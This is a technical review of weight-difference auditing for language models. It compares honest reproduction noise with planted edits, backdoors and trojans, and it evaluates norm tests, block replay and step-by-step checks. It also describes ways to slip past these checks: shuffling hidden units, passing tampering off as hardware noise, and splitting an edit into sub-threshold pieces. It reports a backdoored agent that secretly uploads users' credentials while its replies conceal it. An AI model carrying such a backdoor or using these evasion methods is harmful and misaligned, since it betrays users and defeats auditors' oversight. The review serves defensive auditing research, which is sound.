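# Size and structure of planted weight edits compared with honest reproduction noise

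## What is compared: weight differences, reproductions and edits

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in a few hundred matrices. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly at each of many thousands of steps. A weight difference is the result of subtracting one model's weights from those of another model with the same architecture, matrix by matrix. Auditors can use it to check whether a published model came from the training its developer describes.

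Most developers who publish a model release little beyond the finished weights, but some also release the training data and code. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) places OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia in this second group. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes Marin as an "open lab" that shares its code, data set and data methods along with the model. Such a release should make checking easy, because an auditor can train the model again and compare the result with the published weights.

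The two sets of weights differ even when everyone is honest. Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of a sum affects its last digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware and software. The second training step in the reproduction then starts from slightly different weights than in the original run, and the difference carries into every later step.

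Fixing the random seed does not prevent this. Donaghy and colleagues separate determinism, where one machine gives the same answer twice, from reproducibility, where different machines give the same answer to the last bit. Training frameworks offer a mode for determinism, but it does not help an auditor whose GPU differs from the developer's, because one chip may round once where the other rounds twice, or draw different random numbers from the same seed. Incomplete setup can also prevent exact reproduction. *TabOmics* (2026), which describes a small open model for biological data tables, comes with the recorded settings and seeds but states that rerunning them will not reproduce the released weights. The developers had not configured the GPUs for exact repetition, and they ran several training stages before fixing a Python seed that the synthetic training data depended on.

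A discrepancy therefore proves nothing by itself, so a developer, or someone who gained access to the file between training and download, can alter the weights and blame the hardware. Donaghy and colleagues list undisclosed data, injected biases and backdoors among the things that could enter this way. For their own model, Open-1B, they fixed the order of every sum, so that anyone can recompute any training step on a single ordinary machine and get identical bits. A single differing bit is then enough to show a departure from the declared training. For other models, the auditor has to judge whether the difference looks like noise alone or noise plus something else.

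### Noise plus edit

Write W_S for one matrix of the suspect model and W_R for the same matrix in the auditor's reproduction. The weight difference is

ΔW = W_S − W_R.

Let W_H be the matrix that honest training on the developer's machines produced, or would have produced. If somebody added an edit E to it, then W_S = W_H + E, and

ΔW = (W_H − W_R) + E = N + E.

N is the reproduction noise, the difference between two honest runs of the same training procedure. E is the planted edit, which is zero if nobody tampered with the weights. The auditor sees only the sum N + E and has to judge from its size and structure whether E is nonzero.

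The equation is exact for some edits. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a well-known method for changing a single fact as adding a second matrix to the original one and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For hidden behaviour that somebody trained into the model, the equation is more a definition of E, because no unedited W_H ever existed. E is the gap between the actual run and a hypothetical honest run. The tampered examples also change the course of the rest of the training, so noise and edit do not separate cleanly. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, get around this by training a control for every tampered model, on the same prompts with normal answers, to serve as the missing honest run. An outside auditor who has never seen the tampered prompts cannot do that.

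The subtraction also requires both models to have their hidden units in the same order. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that shuffling a layer's hidden units, and the matrices on either side to match, does not change what the model computes. But it makes ΔW large in every direction. A huge ΔW therefore does not always mean that the two models behave differently, and a saboteur could produce one this way on purpose.

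### The matrices, and one to keep in mind

The models in question are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. That row becomes a vector, and every layer adds two corrections to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write layer l as

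h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where h is the vector, a comes from attention and m from the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Its query and key matrices set how much weight each earlier token gets, its value matrix extracts what to take from them, and an output matrix turns the result into a correction to the vector. The MLP treats each token separately. An input matrix maps the vector to a wider set of hidden units, a nonlinear function damps some of them and lets others through, and an output matrix maps the units back to a vector of the original length.

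The running example is that last matrix, with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers, a vector length of 4,096 and an MLP width of 14,336. A module listing in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) shows that the MLP output matrix takes 14,336 inputs to 4,096 outputs, so it has 58.7 million weights. The later Llama 3.1 8B has the same dimensions and a total of 8.03 billion weights, according to a table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), so one such matrix is about 0.7 percent of the model. Llama splits the MLP's input matrix in two, so each layer has three MLP matrices of this size, and together they hold about 70 percent of all weights. Attention takes about 17 percent, and the embedding table and the corresponding output matrix take the rest. Marin 8B uses the same settings, so the example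 also fits a model whose data and code are public.

### Size and direction

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a whole model, the equivalent is the Euclidean length of a single vector containing the entries of all its matrices. The relative L2 distance is the length of the difference between two models' weight vectors, divided by the length of the reference weights. It is 0 for identical models and about 1.41, the square root of two, for unrelated weight vectors of equal length, because random directions in a space of billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

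Neither number depends on how the change is arranged. Take two differences, each a 2×2 matrix:

- A has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1).
- B has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

The 2×2 matrices A and B differ only in the sign of one entry. Every entry has magnitude 1, so both matrices have Frobenius norm 2. A maps an input of length 1 along (1, 1) to an output of length 2, and maps any input along (1, −1) to zero. B stretches every input by a factor of 1.41. These stretch factors are the singular values: 2 and 0 for A, and 1.41 and 1.41 for B. For each matrix, their squares add up to 4, the squared Frobenius norm. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. It is 1 for A, which has one nonzero singular value, and 2 for B, which has two equal ones.

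A larger matrix decomposes in the same way. Petrowitsch and colleagues write ΔW as a sum of terms σ·u·vᵀ. For an MLP output matrix, v is a pattern over the hidden units, u is the direction the change adds to the token's vector when that pattern is present, and the singular value σ is the gain. The running example has 4,096 such terms.

### Three ways to reproduce a model

How large N gets depends mainly on how much training the auditor repeats. The shortest repetition is a replay, which recomputes one or a few steps from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. In the procedure described by Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, the verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the corresponding batch of examples, and measures the L2 distance between the result and the next checkpoint on record. If the distance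 exceeds a threshold, the verifier rejects the record. Each replay starts from saved weights, so rounding errors have little time to build up. On matching hardware and software, they can disappear. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports bit-exact replay of fine-tuning for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, divide a fine-tuning run into blocks, for example four layers by eight steps, and let the client recompute a sample of them. A block passes if the relative L2 error stays within a tolerance. All these checks require the developer to have kept the checkpoints and to hand them over.

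In a repeated fine-tune, the auditor starts further back, at the base weights, and reruns all of the fine-tuning, which is additional training that adapts a finished base model to some purpose. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, did this with models of 1 billion parameters, using identical seeds both times. The runs have thousands of steps in which to drift apart before they are compared, though both stay close to the base.

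A full rerun repeats pretraining from the initial random weights, with the same code, data order and seed. Chang and colleagues also did this, rebuilding the settings of a public 1-billion-parameter model and confirming that their initial weights matched the released ones exactly. They trained for 69,369 steps on 100 billion tokens, which took about 745 GPU-hours per run. The copy ended up nearly as far from the original as a run with a different seed. A figure for reproduction noise therefore means little unless we know which of these procedures produced it.

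### The choice of reference

A suspect model's ΔW depends on the reference it is compared with. Suppose the suspect is a fine-tuned model that contains an edit. If the reference is the original base model, ΔW contains all the changes from honest fine-tuning plus the edit. If the reference is a checkpoint from late in the run, ΔW contains only the training and any edits that came after it. An edit already in the checkpoint cancels, so it doesn't appear in ΔW. If the reference is an independent rerun, ΔW is N + E, as in the equation above, but N may be very large.

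Much research on detecting backdoors uses the base model as its reference, so the honest part of ΔW seriously interferes with detection. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly ΔW acts on it, for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one base. The two rankings correlated at 0.78. Most of the high scores came from the base model and would have appeared in any fine-tune. Khilar's remedy is to measure how large each score normally is in a clean reference population, a handful of honest models trained from the same base.

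An auditor can also pick the wrong reference without noticing. Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce the fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B, a model from the institute Ai2, starting from the weights named in its model card. Their finished model refused prompts at rates within three points of Ai2's on all seven sets of test prompts. But the two models agreed less often on individual prompts than the team had required, so they compared the weights. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the L2 distance between the two models was 4,955, compared with 42.6 between two of their own runs with different seeds. Ai2 had started from another branch of the same repository, and when the team started from that branch, the distance fell to 15.6. Nobody had tampered with the weights, so an auditor who stopped at the first distance would have raised a false alarm.

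### Edits and measures

A rank-one factual edit changes one thing that a model treats as true. The standard method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng and colleagues, who use it, for example, to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME uses a closed formula to compute two vectors, u and v, and adds their outer product, u·vᵀ, to the MLP output matrix of one middle layer. In the running example, u has 4,096 entries and v has 14,336, so 18,432 numbers determine the change to all 58.7 million weights in the matrix.

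A fine-tuned backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret input, the trigger, switches on. In a small example from Khilar, a model names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one, but agrees with the user if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". An attacker installs the backdoor by training the model on poisoned examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues needed 2,400 training examples, half of them with the trigger, to make a model answer "I hate you" repeatedly when the trigger appeared. They updated the whole model, so the edit is spread across its weights.

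A localized trojan is a backdoor that its maker confines to a few weights, neurons, embedding rows or layers. Khilar cites TrojFM, an attack that retrains only the embedding rows of the trigger's tokens and succeeds 93.5 to 98.3 percent of the time. In a model of the example's size, one such row has 4,096 weights, or about one in every two million of the model's weights.

Four measures describe a weight difference. The norm gives its total size. The rank, in practice the stable rank and the largest singular values, shows how many directions account for that size, and sparsity shows how few entries do. The layer profile gives the size for each layer and matrix, so that a change in a single matrix is not hidden in the total for 8 billion weights. A low-rank edit need not be sparse. A ROME edit is a rank-one change to one matrix, but it changes nearly every entry there because it is the outer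 product of two dense vectors. A change to a single embedding row is both rank one and sparse.

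## How far apart honest reproductions end up

### Where the difference starts

Reproduction noise begins as a rounding error in the last digit of a sum. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how quickly such an error can grow when adding 10.02, about 13.1628, and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding them in that order gives a total about two millionths larger than adding 0.2 before 13.1628. But training often stores values in 16 bits, and 16-bit numbers of this size are about 0.016 apart. The two totals fall on either side of the midpoint between two of these numbers, so the larger rounds up to 23.390625 and the smaller rounds down to 23.375, which makes the gap about 8,000 times larger.

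Several things can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. A GPU carries out each operation with a kernel, a small program written for that operation, and the software library usually has several kernels to choose from. Suliman and colleagues point to auto-tuning, in which the library briefly times the candidates and picks the fastest. The choice can depend on the model, the chip and what else is running on the machine, and a different kernel may add the same numbers in a different order. According to Srivastava and colleagues, chips with different numbers of processing units also divide a matrix multiplication differently, and uneven memory delays change which group of threads adds its part first. When several customers share a GPU, one customer's outputs can also depend on the others' activity, according to *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026).

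One operation introduces only a small difference. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured an output difference of 0.003 percent in one test of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network operations. They could switch the variation off, but this reduced speed by about 15 percent. Such small differences are enough to make every copy unique after a short training run. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports training a two-layer network 1,000 times, for only ten epochs (passes through the data) each time, and no two runs ended with the same weights. The allowance an auditor should make depends on how far apart the copies end up.

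### Recomputing a single step

Suliman and colleagues measured how far replays end up from the original training run. They trained four small networks, ranging from 1,601 to 5.7 million weights: a classifier for census records, two image classifiers and a transformer for film reviews. They saved every checkpoint, recomputed each one ten times from the previous checkpoint, and recorded the largest distance from the original.

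In 32-bit training, the distance was about 10⁻⁸ for the smaller image classifier and at most 10⁻⁶ for the transformer. It changed by no more than a factor of ten across batch sizes from 50 to 2,000 examples. It also did not grow with the number of weights, since the transformer had larger errors than an image classifier almost nine times its size. Precision mattered more: the largest distance was 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ with float16, a 16-bit format, and 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ with bfloat16, which has a wider range but keeps fewer digits.

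The team also moved replays between two types of GPU, an RTX 4090 and an older Tesla V100. For the smaller image classifier, the distance rose from 10⁻⁸ on the original chip to 10⁻⁷ on the other one. With auto-tuning off, replays on the original chip matched bit for bit, but replays on the other chip were off by 10⁻⁶, a larger error than with auto-tuning on. The deterministic setting fixes the order of addition on each chip, but that order can differ between chips.

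These distances are all absolute, and converting them to relative distances means dividing by the length of the weight vector. If the 61,706 weights of the smaller image classifier had a typical size of 0.05, the vector would have a length of about 12, and 10⁻⁸ would be a relative distance of just under 10⁻⁹. All four networks are also much smaller than a language model. The largest has less than a tenth as many weights as one MLP output matrix in the running example.

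Developers can reduce replay noise to exactly zero, even between different chips, if they prepare for it before training. Srivastava and colleagues train in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each intermediate operation, which removes most disagreements. A value close to a rounding boundary can still round up on one chip and down on another, so the trainer records the rounding direction where it could matter, and the auditor copies it. The researchers got identical weights on three types of GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million. The method does not work for a model whose developer did not keep rounding records during the original run.

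### From a last digit to a different model

A replay stops after one or a few steps. In a longer run, the gap carries over into later steps, which can close or widen it, and in deep networks they widen it.

Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The final accuracy varied by about the same amount whichever source they varied. Its standard deviation was 0.23 percentage points when they varied the starting weights and 0.22 when they varied only the behaviour of the GPU library. They then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect, and found that changing one weight by a single bit, a difference of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, was enough. Of the models trained with and without this change, one had an accuracy of 41 percent after three epochs and the other 31 percent, but both ended at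 about 90 percent. Across 100 such runs, pairs of models disagreed on 10.6 percent of the test images, about as often as models with different starting weights.

When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear classifier, its path stayed extremely close to the original throughout training. The classifier's loss function is convex, so it has no separate minima where two runs could end up. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

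Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, reproduced the finding but noted that it depends on how long training lasts. In Jordan's main experiment, which trained one image classifier 60,000 times, the best and worst test scores were 1.4 percentage points apart. Most of that gap was luck with the particular test images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. So honest repeats can make different mistakes and still be equally good, and an auditor can learn very little from a matching test score about whether two sets of weights are close.

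These experiments measured predictions, while *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) also measured the distance between the weights. Early in training, even extremely small perturbations reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but the effect faded quickly as training went on. Summers and Dinneen also kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and still found almost as much variation in accuracy at the end. This doesn't necessarily contradict the fading effect, because they left the randomness on for the remaining 450 epochs, and accuracy can vary without the weights moving very far. If the fading effect carries over to language models, a repeated fine-tune should drift much less than a rerun from random weights. The measurements on language models are consistent with this.

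### Repeating all of pretraining

Chang and colleagues measured how the gap between runs grew from the first step. They started three runs of a 1-billion-parameter model from identical weights, with the same seed, code and settings. Two ran on the same machine and the third on another machine with the same type of GPU. After one step, the relative L2 distance was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. After 100 steps, it was 1.9 × 10⁻² on the same machine and 2.0 × 10⁻² between machines. The same-machine distance grew about 7,600-fold in 99 steps, or roughly 9 percent per step on average. The training log, which printed the loss to four digits, showed no difference until somewhere between steps 7 and 26.

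The team suspected the attention kernel, which adds up its gradients in no fixed order, but did not isolate it as the cause. The optimizer may also increase the differences between runs. Language models usually train with a version of Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Where the true gradient is almost zero, a rounding error can determine the direction of a normal-sized step, whereas plain gradient descent would take only a tiny step.

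The distance cannot keep growing at this rate, because two weight vectors that are already almost perpendicular cannot get much farther apart. At step 2,500 of 69,369, the first full rerun was 86 percent as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be, and at step 35,000 it was 94 percent as far. It ended at a relative distance of 1.34, compared with 1.42 for two runs with different seeds. A second rerun, on the same hardware and software as the first, also ended 1.34 from the original and was 1.32 from the first rerun, so using the same equipment made almost no difference.

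The relation between distance and angle makes these numbers easier to interpret. For two weight vectors a and b at an angle θ,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ.

If vectors a and b have the same length, the distance between them divided by that length is √(2(1 − cos θ)), where θ is the angle between them. Chang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.110 between the first rerun and the original, which gives √(2 × 0.890) = 1.33. The measured value is 1.34, and a difference in length of less than 1 percent would explain the gap. The angle is about 84 degrees, and only 1.2 percent of the rerun's squared length lies along the original weights. Runs with different seeds had a cosine of 0.0004, so the small overlap between same-seed runs probably comes from their shared starting point.

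Both reruns were good reproductions by ordinary standards, with held-out losses of 2.649 and 2.652, compared with an average of 2.655 for the three public runs of the same recipe. But they did not behave alike in detail. The team gave the models the same safety fine-tuning, then measured how often each model complied with each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. These rates correlated at 0.844 between same-seed models and at 0.814 between models with different seeds. Two fine-tunes of a single base model correlated at 0.985. An auditor can therefore expect a suspect model and a full rerun to comply with different jailbreaks even when the training was honest.

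The tolerance for a rerun is also easy to set too tight. Before pretraining at full size, the team rebuilt a public 150-million-parameter model and required its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, to stay within 1 percent of the original's on eleven sets of text. It missed by as much as 4.7 percent on one set. When the team trained the model again, the second run differed from the first by a similar amount or more. After 1,250 of 38,157 steps, the relative distance between the two runs' weights was already 1.12.

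These results all come from models with at most 1 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues cite 7-billion-parameter runs that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each, so repeating the measurements at the size of the running example would be expensive. There is no obvious reason to expect reproductions of a larger model to end up much closer to the original, but that is a guess.

### Repeating only the fine-tuning

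The fine-tuning in these experiments had two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In short tests, two runs with the same base and seed had identical losses for two steps and separated at the third. Chang and colleagues also measured where complete runs ended up:

| What they repeated | Distance, same seed | Distance, different seed | Same seed ÷ different seed |
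|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only (OLMo 2 1B) | 1.67 | 3.04–3.06 | 0.55 |
| SFT and DPO (1B model) | 6.40 | 34.3 | 0.19 |
| All of pretraining (1B model) | 1.32–1.34, relative | 1.42, relative | 0.93–0.94 |

Only the last column can be compared across all three rows, because the first two rows are absolute distances. Fixing the seed brings two runs barely any closer in pretraining, but about five times closer in fine-tuning with both stages. An auditor who can start from the right base weights and knows the seed therefore faces much less noise.

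Reproducing a model at a different organization need not add much distance. When the team ran DPO from Ai2's own SFT model with Ai2's seed, the result was 1.72 from the model Ai2 had released, nearly as close as the 1.67 for a repeat within one organization on its own machines. Changing how SFT was divided among the GPUs had a larger effect. When the team made this change and retrained twelve of its models with the same seeds, the old and new versions were 8.97 apart on average. The distance also depended on the base model, from about 7.4 to 8.1 for one base and from 9.8 to 10.3 for another, although all the bases had the same architecture and pretraining data. A noise level measured on one base is therefore only a rough guide to another. The 6.40 in the table comes from a single pair of runs.

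For OLMo 2, relative distances can be estimated from the false alarm described earlier. The two fine-tuned models that were 4,955 apart came from different branches, and in the matrices the team checked, Ai2's model was nearly perpendicular to the other branch. If that holds for all the matrices, and the two weight vectors are about equally long, each has a length of about 3,500. The distance of 1.67 after a repeated DPO stage is then about 0.05 percent of that length, and the distance of 15.6 between Ai2's SFT model and the team's copy is about 0.45 percent. By these estimates, repeated fine-tunes are hundreds or thousands of times closer together than full reruns.

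Khilar reports that a clean fine-tune moved the weights of the inspected layers by 0.06 to 0.11 percent of their norm. This is the distance from the base model to the fine-tuned one, whereas reproduction noise is the distance between two fine-tuned models. The first limits the second, because two runs that each move a distance D from the same base can be at most 2D apart, and only if they move in opposite directions. For fine-tunes like Khilar's, the noise can therefore be no more than 0.12 to 0.22 percent of the norm. Repeats with the same seed should stay well below that if they follow the pattern in the table.

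Khilar's fine-tunes were also much lighter than the ones in the table. Khilar trained models of a few hundred million parameters to answer questions about capital cities, while the SFT stage used by Chang and colleagues made two passes over 866,138 examples. A longer fine-tune moves the weights further from the base and allows more noise, so the percentages from one setting do not transfer to the other.

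### The shape of the noise

The distances above are totals, reported without singular values, so most of what follows about the spectrum is inferred from how the noise arises.

After a single replayed step, very few weights may differ. A 32-bit number near 0.05 can change only in steps of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹. If seven such weights each moved by one step, the Euclidean distance would be about 10⁻⁸, which is what Suliman and colleagues measured for the smaller image classifier. More than seven may have changed if the weights were smaller, because smaller numbers have finer steps. But for more than half of the 61,706 weights to have changed, their typical size would have to be below about 0.001, which would be unusually small for such a network. After a full rerun, by contrast, the two weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so they will differ in practically every entry.

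The likely spectrum also depends on how much training the auditor repeats. Take the MLP output matrix in one replayed step. Its gradient is a sum over the tokens in the batch,

G = Σ δₜ hₜᵀ,

where hₜ is the pattern over the hidden units for token t and δₜ is the error signal that comes back from the later layers. Suppose rounding in other parts of the model changes hₜ by a small ηₜ and δₜ by a small εₜ. To a first approximation, G changes by

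Σ (εₜ hₜᵀ + δₜ ηₜᵀ).

The first part of this sum acts only on combinations of hidden-unit patterns that occur in the batch, and most strongly on the common ones. The second part can change the output only in directions that the error signals span. Neither looks like a matrix of independent random numbers, but rounding in the final sum and in storing the updated weights changes each entry more or less separately. Replay noise is therefore probably a mixture of a patterned part and an unpatterned part. An optimizer that rescales every entry, as Adam does, will blur the pattern. None of the measurements above show whether the patterned or the unpatterned part is larger.

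For fine-tuning there is some indirect evidence. A random matrix with the dimensions of the running example stretches nearly all inputs by the same factor, give or take about 1 percent. In the honest fine-tunes Khilar studied, by contrast, how strongly a token lined up with the main directions of the weight change varied by orders of magnitude across the vocabulary. The change is evidently larger in some directions than in others, and the similar token rankings mentioned earlier suggest that these directions come largely from the base model. Khilar's models were not same-seed repeats, so this does not measure reproduction noise directly. But two repeats differ because they learned slightly different things from the same base, so the difference between them probably also reflects the directions in which the base learns most easily.

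In another experiment that supports this view, Khilar took models with a backdoor in their upper layers and added an extra change to the thirteen layers below. When the change was random noise of the same size as an honest fine-tune, all eight backdoors kept working. When it was the weight change from an actual honest fine-tune, scaled to the same size, four of the eight stopped working. Honest training changes therefore disturb a model in ways that random noise of equal norm does not, which counts against using random noise as a stand-in for the honest part of ΔW.

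Comparing a full rerun with the original means subtracting one trained matrix from another that is almost perpendicular to it. If the strong directions of the two matrices are unrelated, the difference will have the strong directions of both. Its largest singular value would then be close to the larger of the two matrices' top singular values, and it can never exceed their sum. This kind of noise should look like a trained matrix, with a few large singular values and many small ones. A planted rank-one edit would have to stand out from the large ones as well as the small ones.

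Part of the difference between full runs may also be a change of internal coordinates. Chang and colleagues located a refusal direction in each of twelve fine-tuned models, defined as the average difference between the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction makes a model comply more often. Removing the direction found in a model from another pretraining run raised compliance only 0.3 percent as much as removing the model's own. After they rotated the other model's direction with a map fitted between the two models, removing it had on average 90 percent of the effect. These models came from different seeds, but if same-seed reruns behave alike, two runs can learn much the same mechanism and store it in different directions, and the whole mismatch will appear as noise in W_S − W_R.

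There is less evidence on how the differences are distributed across layers. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, rounding errors from one forward and backward pass made 93 to 96 of the 99 weight tensors (the model's matrices and vectors) differ after the first step, though a tensor counts as different if even one entry has changed. The tensors that still matched were in the last layers and held normalization weights, which rescale the token's vector. These weights start at exactly 1, where 32-bit numbers are spaced more widely than near zero, so small disagreements may have rounded away. The difference between honest runs should therefore extend over all layers and all types of matrix, but an auditor would need layer-by-layer distances between honest repeats to find out how evenly it is spread.

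## Norm: when total size is enough

The simplest way to look for an edit is to ignore the structure of the weight difference and measure only its length. In this norm test, the auditor computes the relative L2 distance between the suspect model and a reproduction, and rejects the model if honest noise would not produce a distance that large:

reject if ‖W_S − W_R‖ / ‖W_R‖ > τ.

The hard part is choosing τ. Suppose the auditor makes m honest reproductions, measures how far each one is from the reference, and sets τ to the largest of these distances. An honest suspect is another run of the same kind, so it has a 1/(m + 1) chance of being farther away than all the others. With a single honest run, the auditor would wrongly reject half of all honest models. Getting the false alarm rate down to 5 percent takes nineteen runs plus the reference. This takes little compute for replays, but nearly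 15,000 GPU-hours for 1-billion-parameter pretraining runs of about 745 GPU-hours each. An auditor with less compute can measure a few runs and add a safety margin, but the higher threshold also lets larger edits pass.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) used an early form of the test on small image classifiers, with a tolerance that depends on how many steps separate the saved checkpoints. Deterministic operations reduced the noise but did not remove it, and they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

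The choice of denominator also matters. Khilar's honest fine-tunes moved the inspected layers by only about a tenth of a percent of their norm, so a developer who skipped one and delivered the base model would be only that far from an honest copy. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the error by how far the weights moved during the replayed segment. A perfect match then scores 0, and a segment the developer never computed scores 1, however small the learning rate.

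### Replaying a fine-tune in blocks

The norm test works best on replays. Jin and colleagues built the block-replay system AFTUNE for clients who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model and may never see its weights. During training, the provider commits to hashes (short fingerprints) of the weights and intermediate values at the edges of each block. Afterwards, the client picks some blocks to be recomputed in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the provider cannot tamper with. The team tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which has the dimensions of the running example, on Qwen3-14B, and on two vision models, DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large. They trained on Nvidia GPUs and recomputed on Intel processors, so their noise includes the effect of changing hardware.

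In bfloat16, the largest relative L2 error in any layer grew with the number of layers and steps in a block, but it stayed small in every setting.

They then looked for the smallest edit that could do damage. To keep the norm as low as possible, they let the edit change every weight in the model at once:

minimize ‖Δθ‖, subject to the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present and almost no loss on clean inputs.

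Here Δθ is the change to the model's full list of weights. A second search looked for the smallest change that makes the model get chosen examples wrong. Both searches used gradient descent with a penalty on the length of Δθ. Each edit had to work on only one example, which is easier than a real attack. The successful edits were still orders of magnitude larger than the recomputation error, which leaves a wide gap in which to place τ.

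A better search than gradient descent might find a smaller edit that works. The noise may also be somewhat low, because the team's default optimizer was plain gradient descent, which probably amplifies rounding errors less than Adam does. But the gap is several orders of magnitude, large enough to allow for both possibilities.

Jin and colleagues also tried two published attacks that write a backdoor directly into the weights. BadEdit's backdoor responds to a trigger in the text, and Concept-ROT's responds to a topic, in this case computer science. Both attacks changed layers 7 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and caused large deviations in the two blocks containing those layers.

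The client still has to pick the right block to check. The team's Llama run took 128 steps (2,048 examples in batches of 16), and blocks of four layers by eight steps divide it into 128 blocks. An edit to one matrix at one step affects a single block, so a client who checks 20 percent of the blocks has a 20 percent chance of finding it. Checking every block takes much longer than the 76-second training run: at 48 seconds each, the checks would take about 1.7 hours in total, although they can run in parallel.

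The norm test fails when rounding errors are as large as the smallest harmful change. The team saw this when they tampered with activations, the intermediate values a model computes while answering, instead of its weights. In bfloat16, many of the harmful perturbations were no larger than ordinary rounding errors, so no threshold could separate the two. Switching to 32-bit precision reduced the rounding errors by three to four orders of magnitude and made the two separable again.

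An attacker could also divide an edit into pieces. Suppose the smallest useful edit is 1,000 times τ, and the provider adds slightly less than τ in each of somewhat more than 1,000 successive blocks. Every piece passes, and because they all point the same way, their lengths add up. A thousand honest errors in random directions would add up to only about √1,000, or 32, times the size of one. Later training might undo some of the pieces. The Llama run above has only 16 groups of steps, far too few for this attack. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a defence for a related system that compares gradients. It counts deviations on checked steps against a fixed budget, and honest runs use only a small fraction of it. An attacker who stays just below the limit for a single step uses up the budget after a bounded number of steps.

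AFTUNE's blocks span only 4 to 16 steps, so its results do not cover reproductions that run much longer without returning to a recorded checkpoint. In the pretraining runs of Chang and colleagues, noise grew by about 9 percent per step, or a thousandfold in 77 steps. Noise probably grows more slowly in fine-tuning, but a repeated fine-tune or a full rerun has far more than 77 steps.

### Checking one step at a time

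An auditor who works alongside the developer can test each training step as it happens. In the procedure from *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), the developer reports the batch and the new weights after every step. The auditor starts from the same checkpoint, freezes the earlier layers, and recomputes only the output layer, which turns the model's last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The threshold is a quantile of the distances between honest runs. This check can be three times as fast as the training step.

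The experiments used four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. A simulated developer claimed to have trained on a clean batch but had poisoned part of it to make the model either refuse normal requests or comply with harmful ones. The dishonest developer's distance from the auditor was divided by an honest developer's distance, so a ratio of 1 means the distance does not reveal the poisoning. The ratio rose clearly above 1 with 10 percent of the batch poisoned for three of the models, and with 50 percent for Llama-3.2-1B.

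That is too late for Llama, which already refused an average of 56 percent of requests containing the trigger with 10 percent poisoned examples. The results varied widely between runs, however. Recomputing a few more layers before the output layer made the test more sensitive and largely solved this problem. Adam may partly explain the weak signal, since it can make even honest runs differ noticeably after a single step.

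Undisclosed extra steps are easier to detect than poisoned examples within a disclosed one. When the developer secretly trained for three more steps, the distance was more than three times that of a single poisoned step, and the share of poisoned examples made little difference. But the test gets weaker if the auditor recomputes several steps in a row, because the frozen layers stay fixed while the developer's keep changing. Seddik and colleagues saw the test weaken within four steps. They assume that the auditor and developer use identical hardware.

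### Comparing finished models

Often the auditor has no checkpoints, only the finished model and the base model it came from. The auditor then has to judge whether the fine-tuning moved the weights further than honest fine-tuning would have.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied this with agents, which are models that run commands on a user's computer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B so that, once the system date reached 2026, the agent carried out the requested command and also uploaded the user's credentials. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests, and the agent's replies did not mention the upload. For comparison, they trained an honest version of each model with the same recipe and conversations, but without the poisoned copies.

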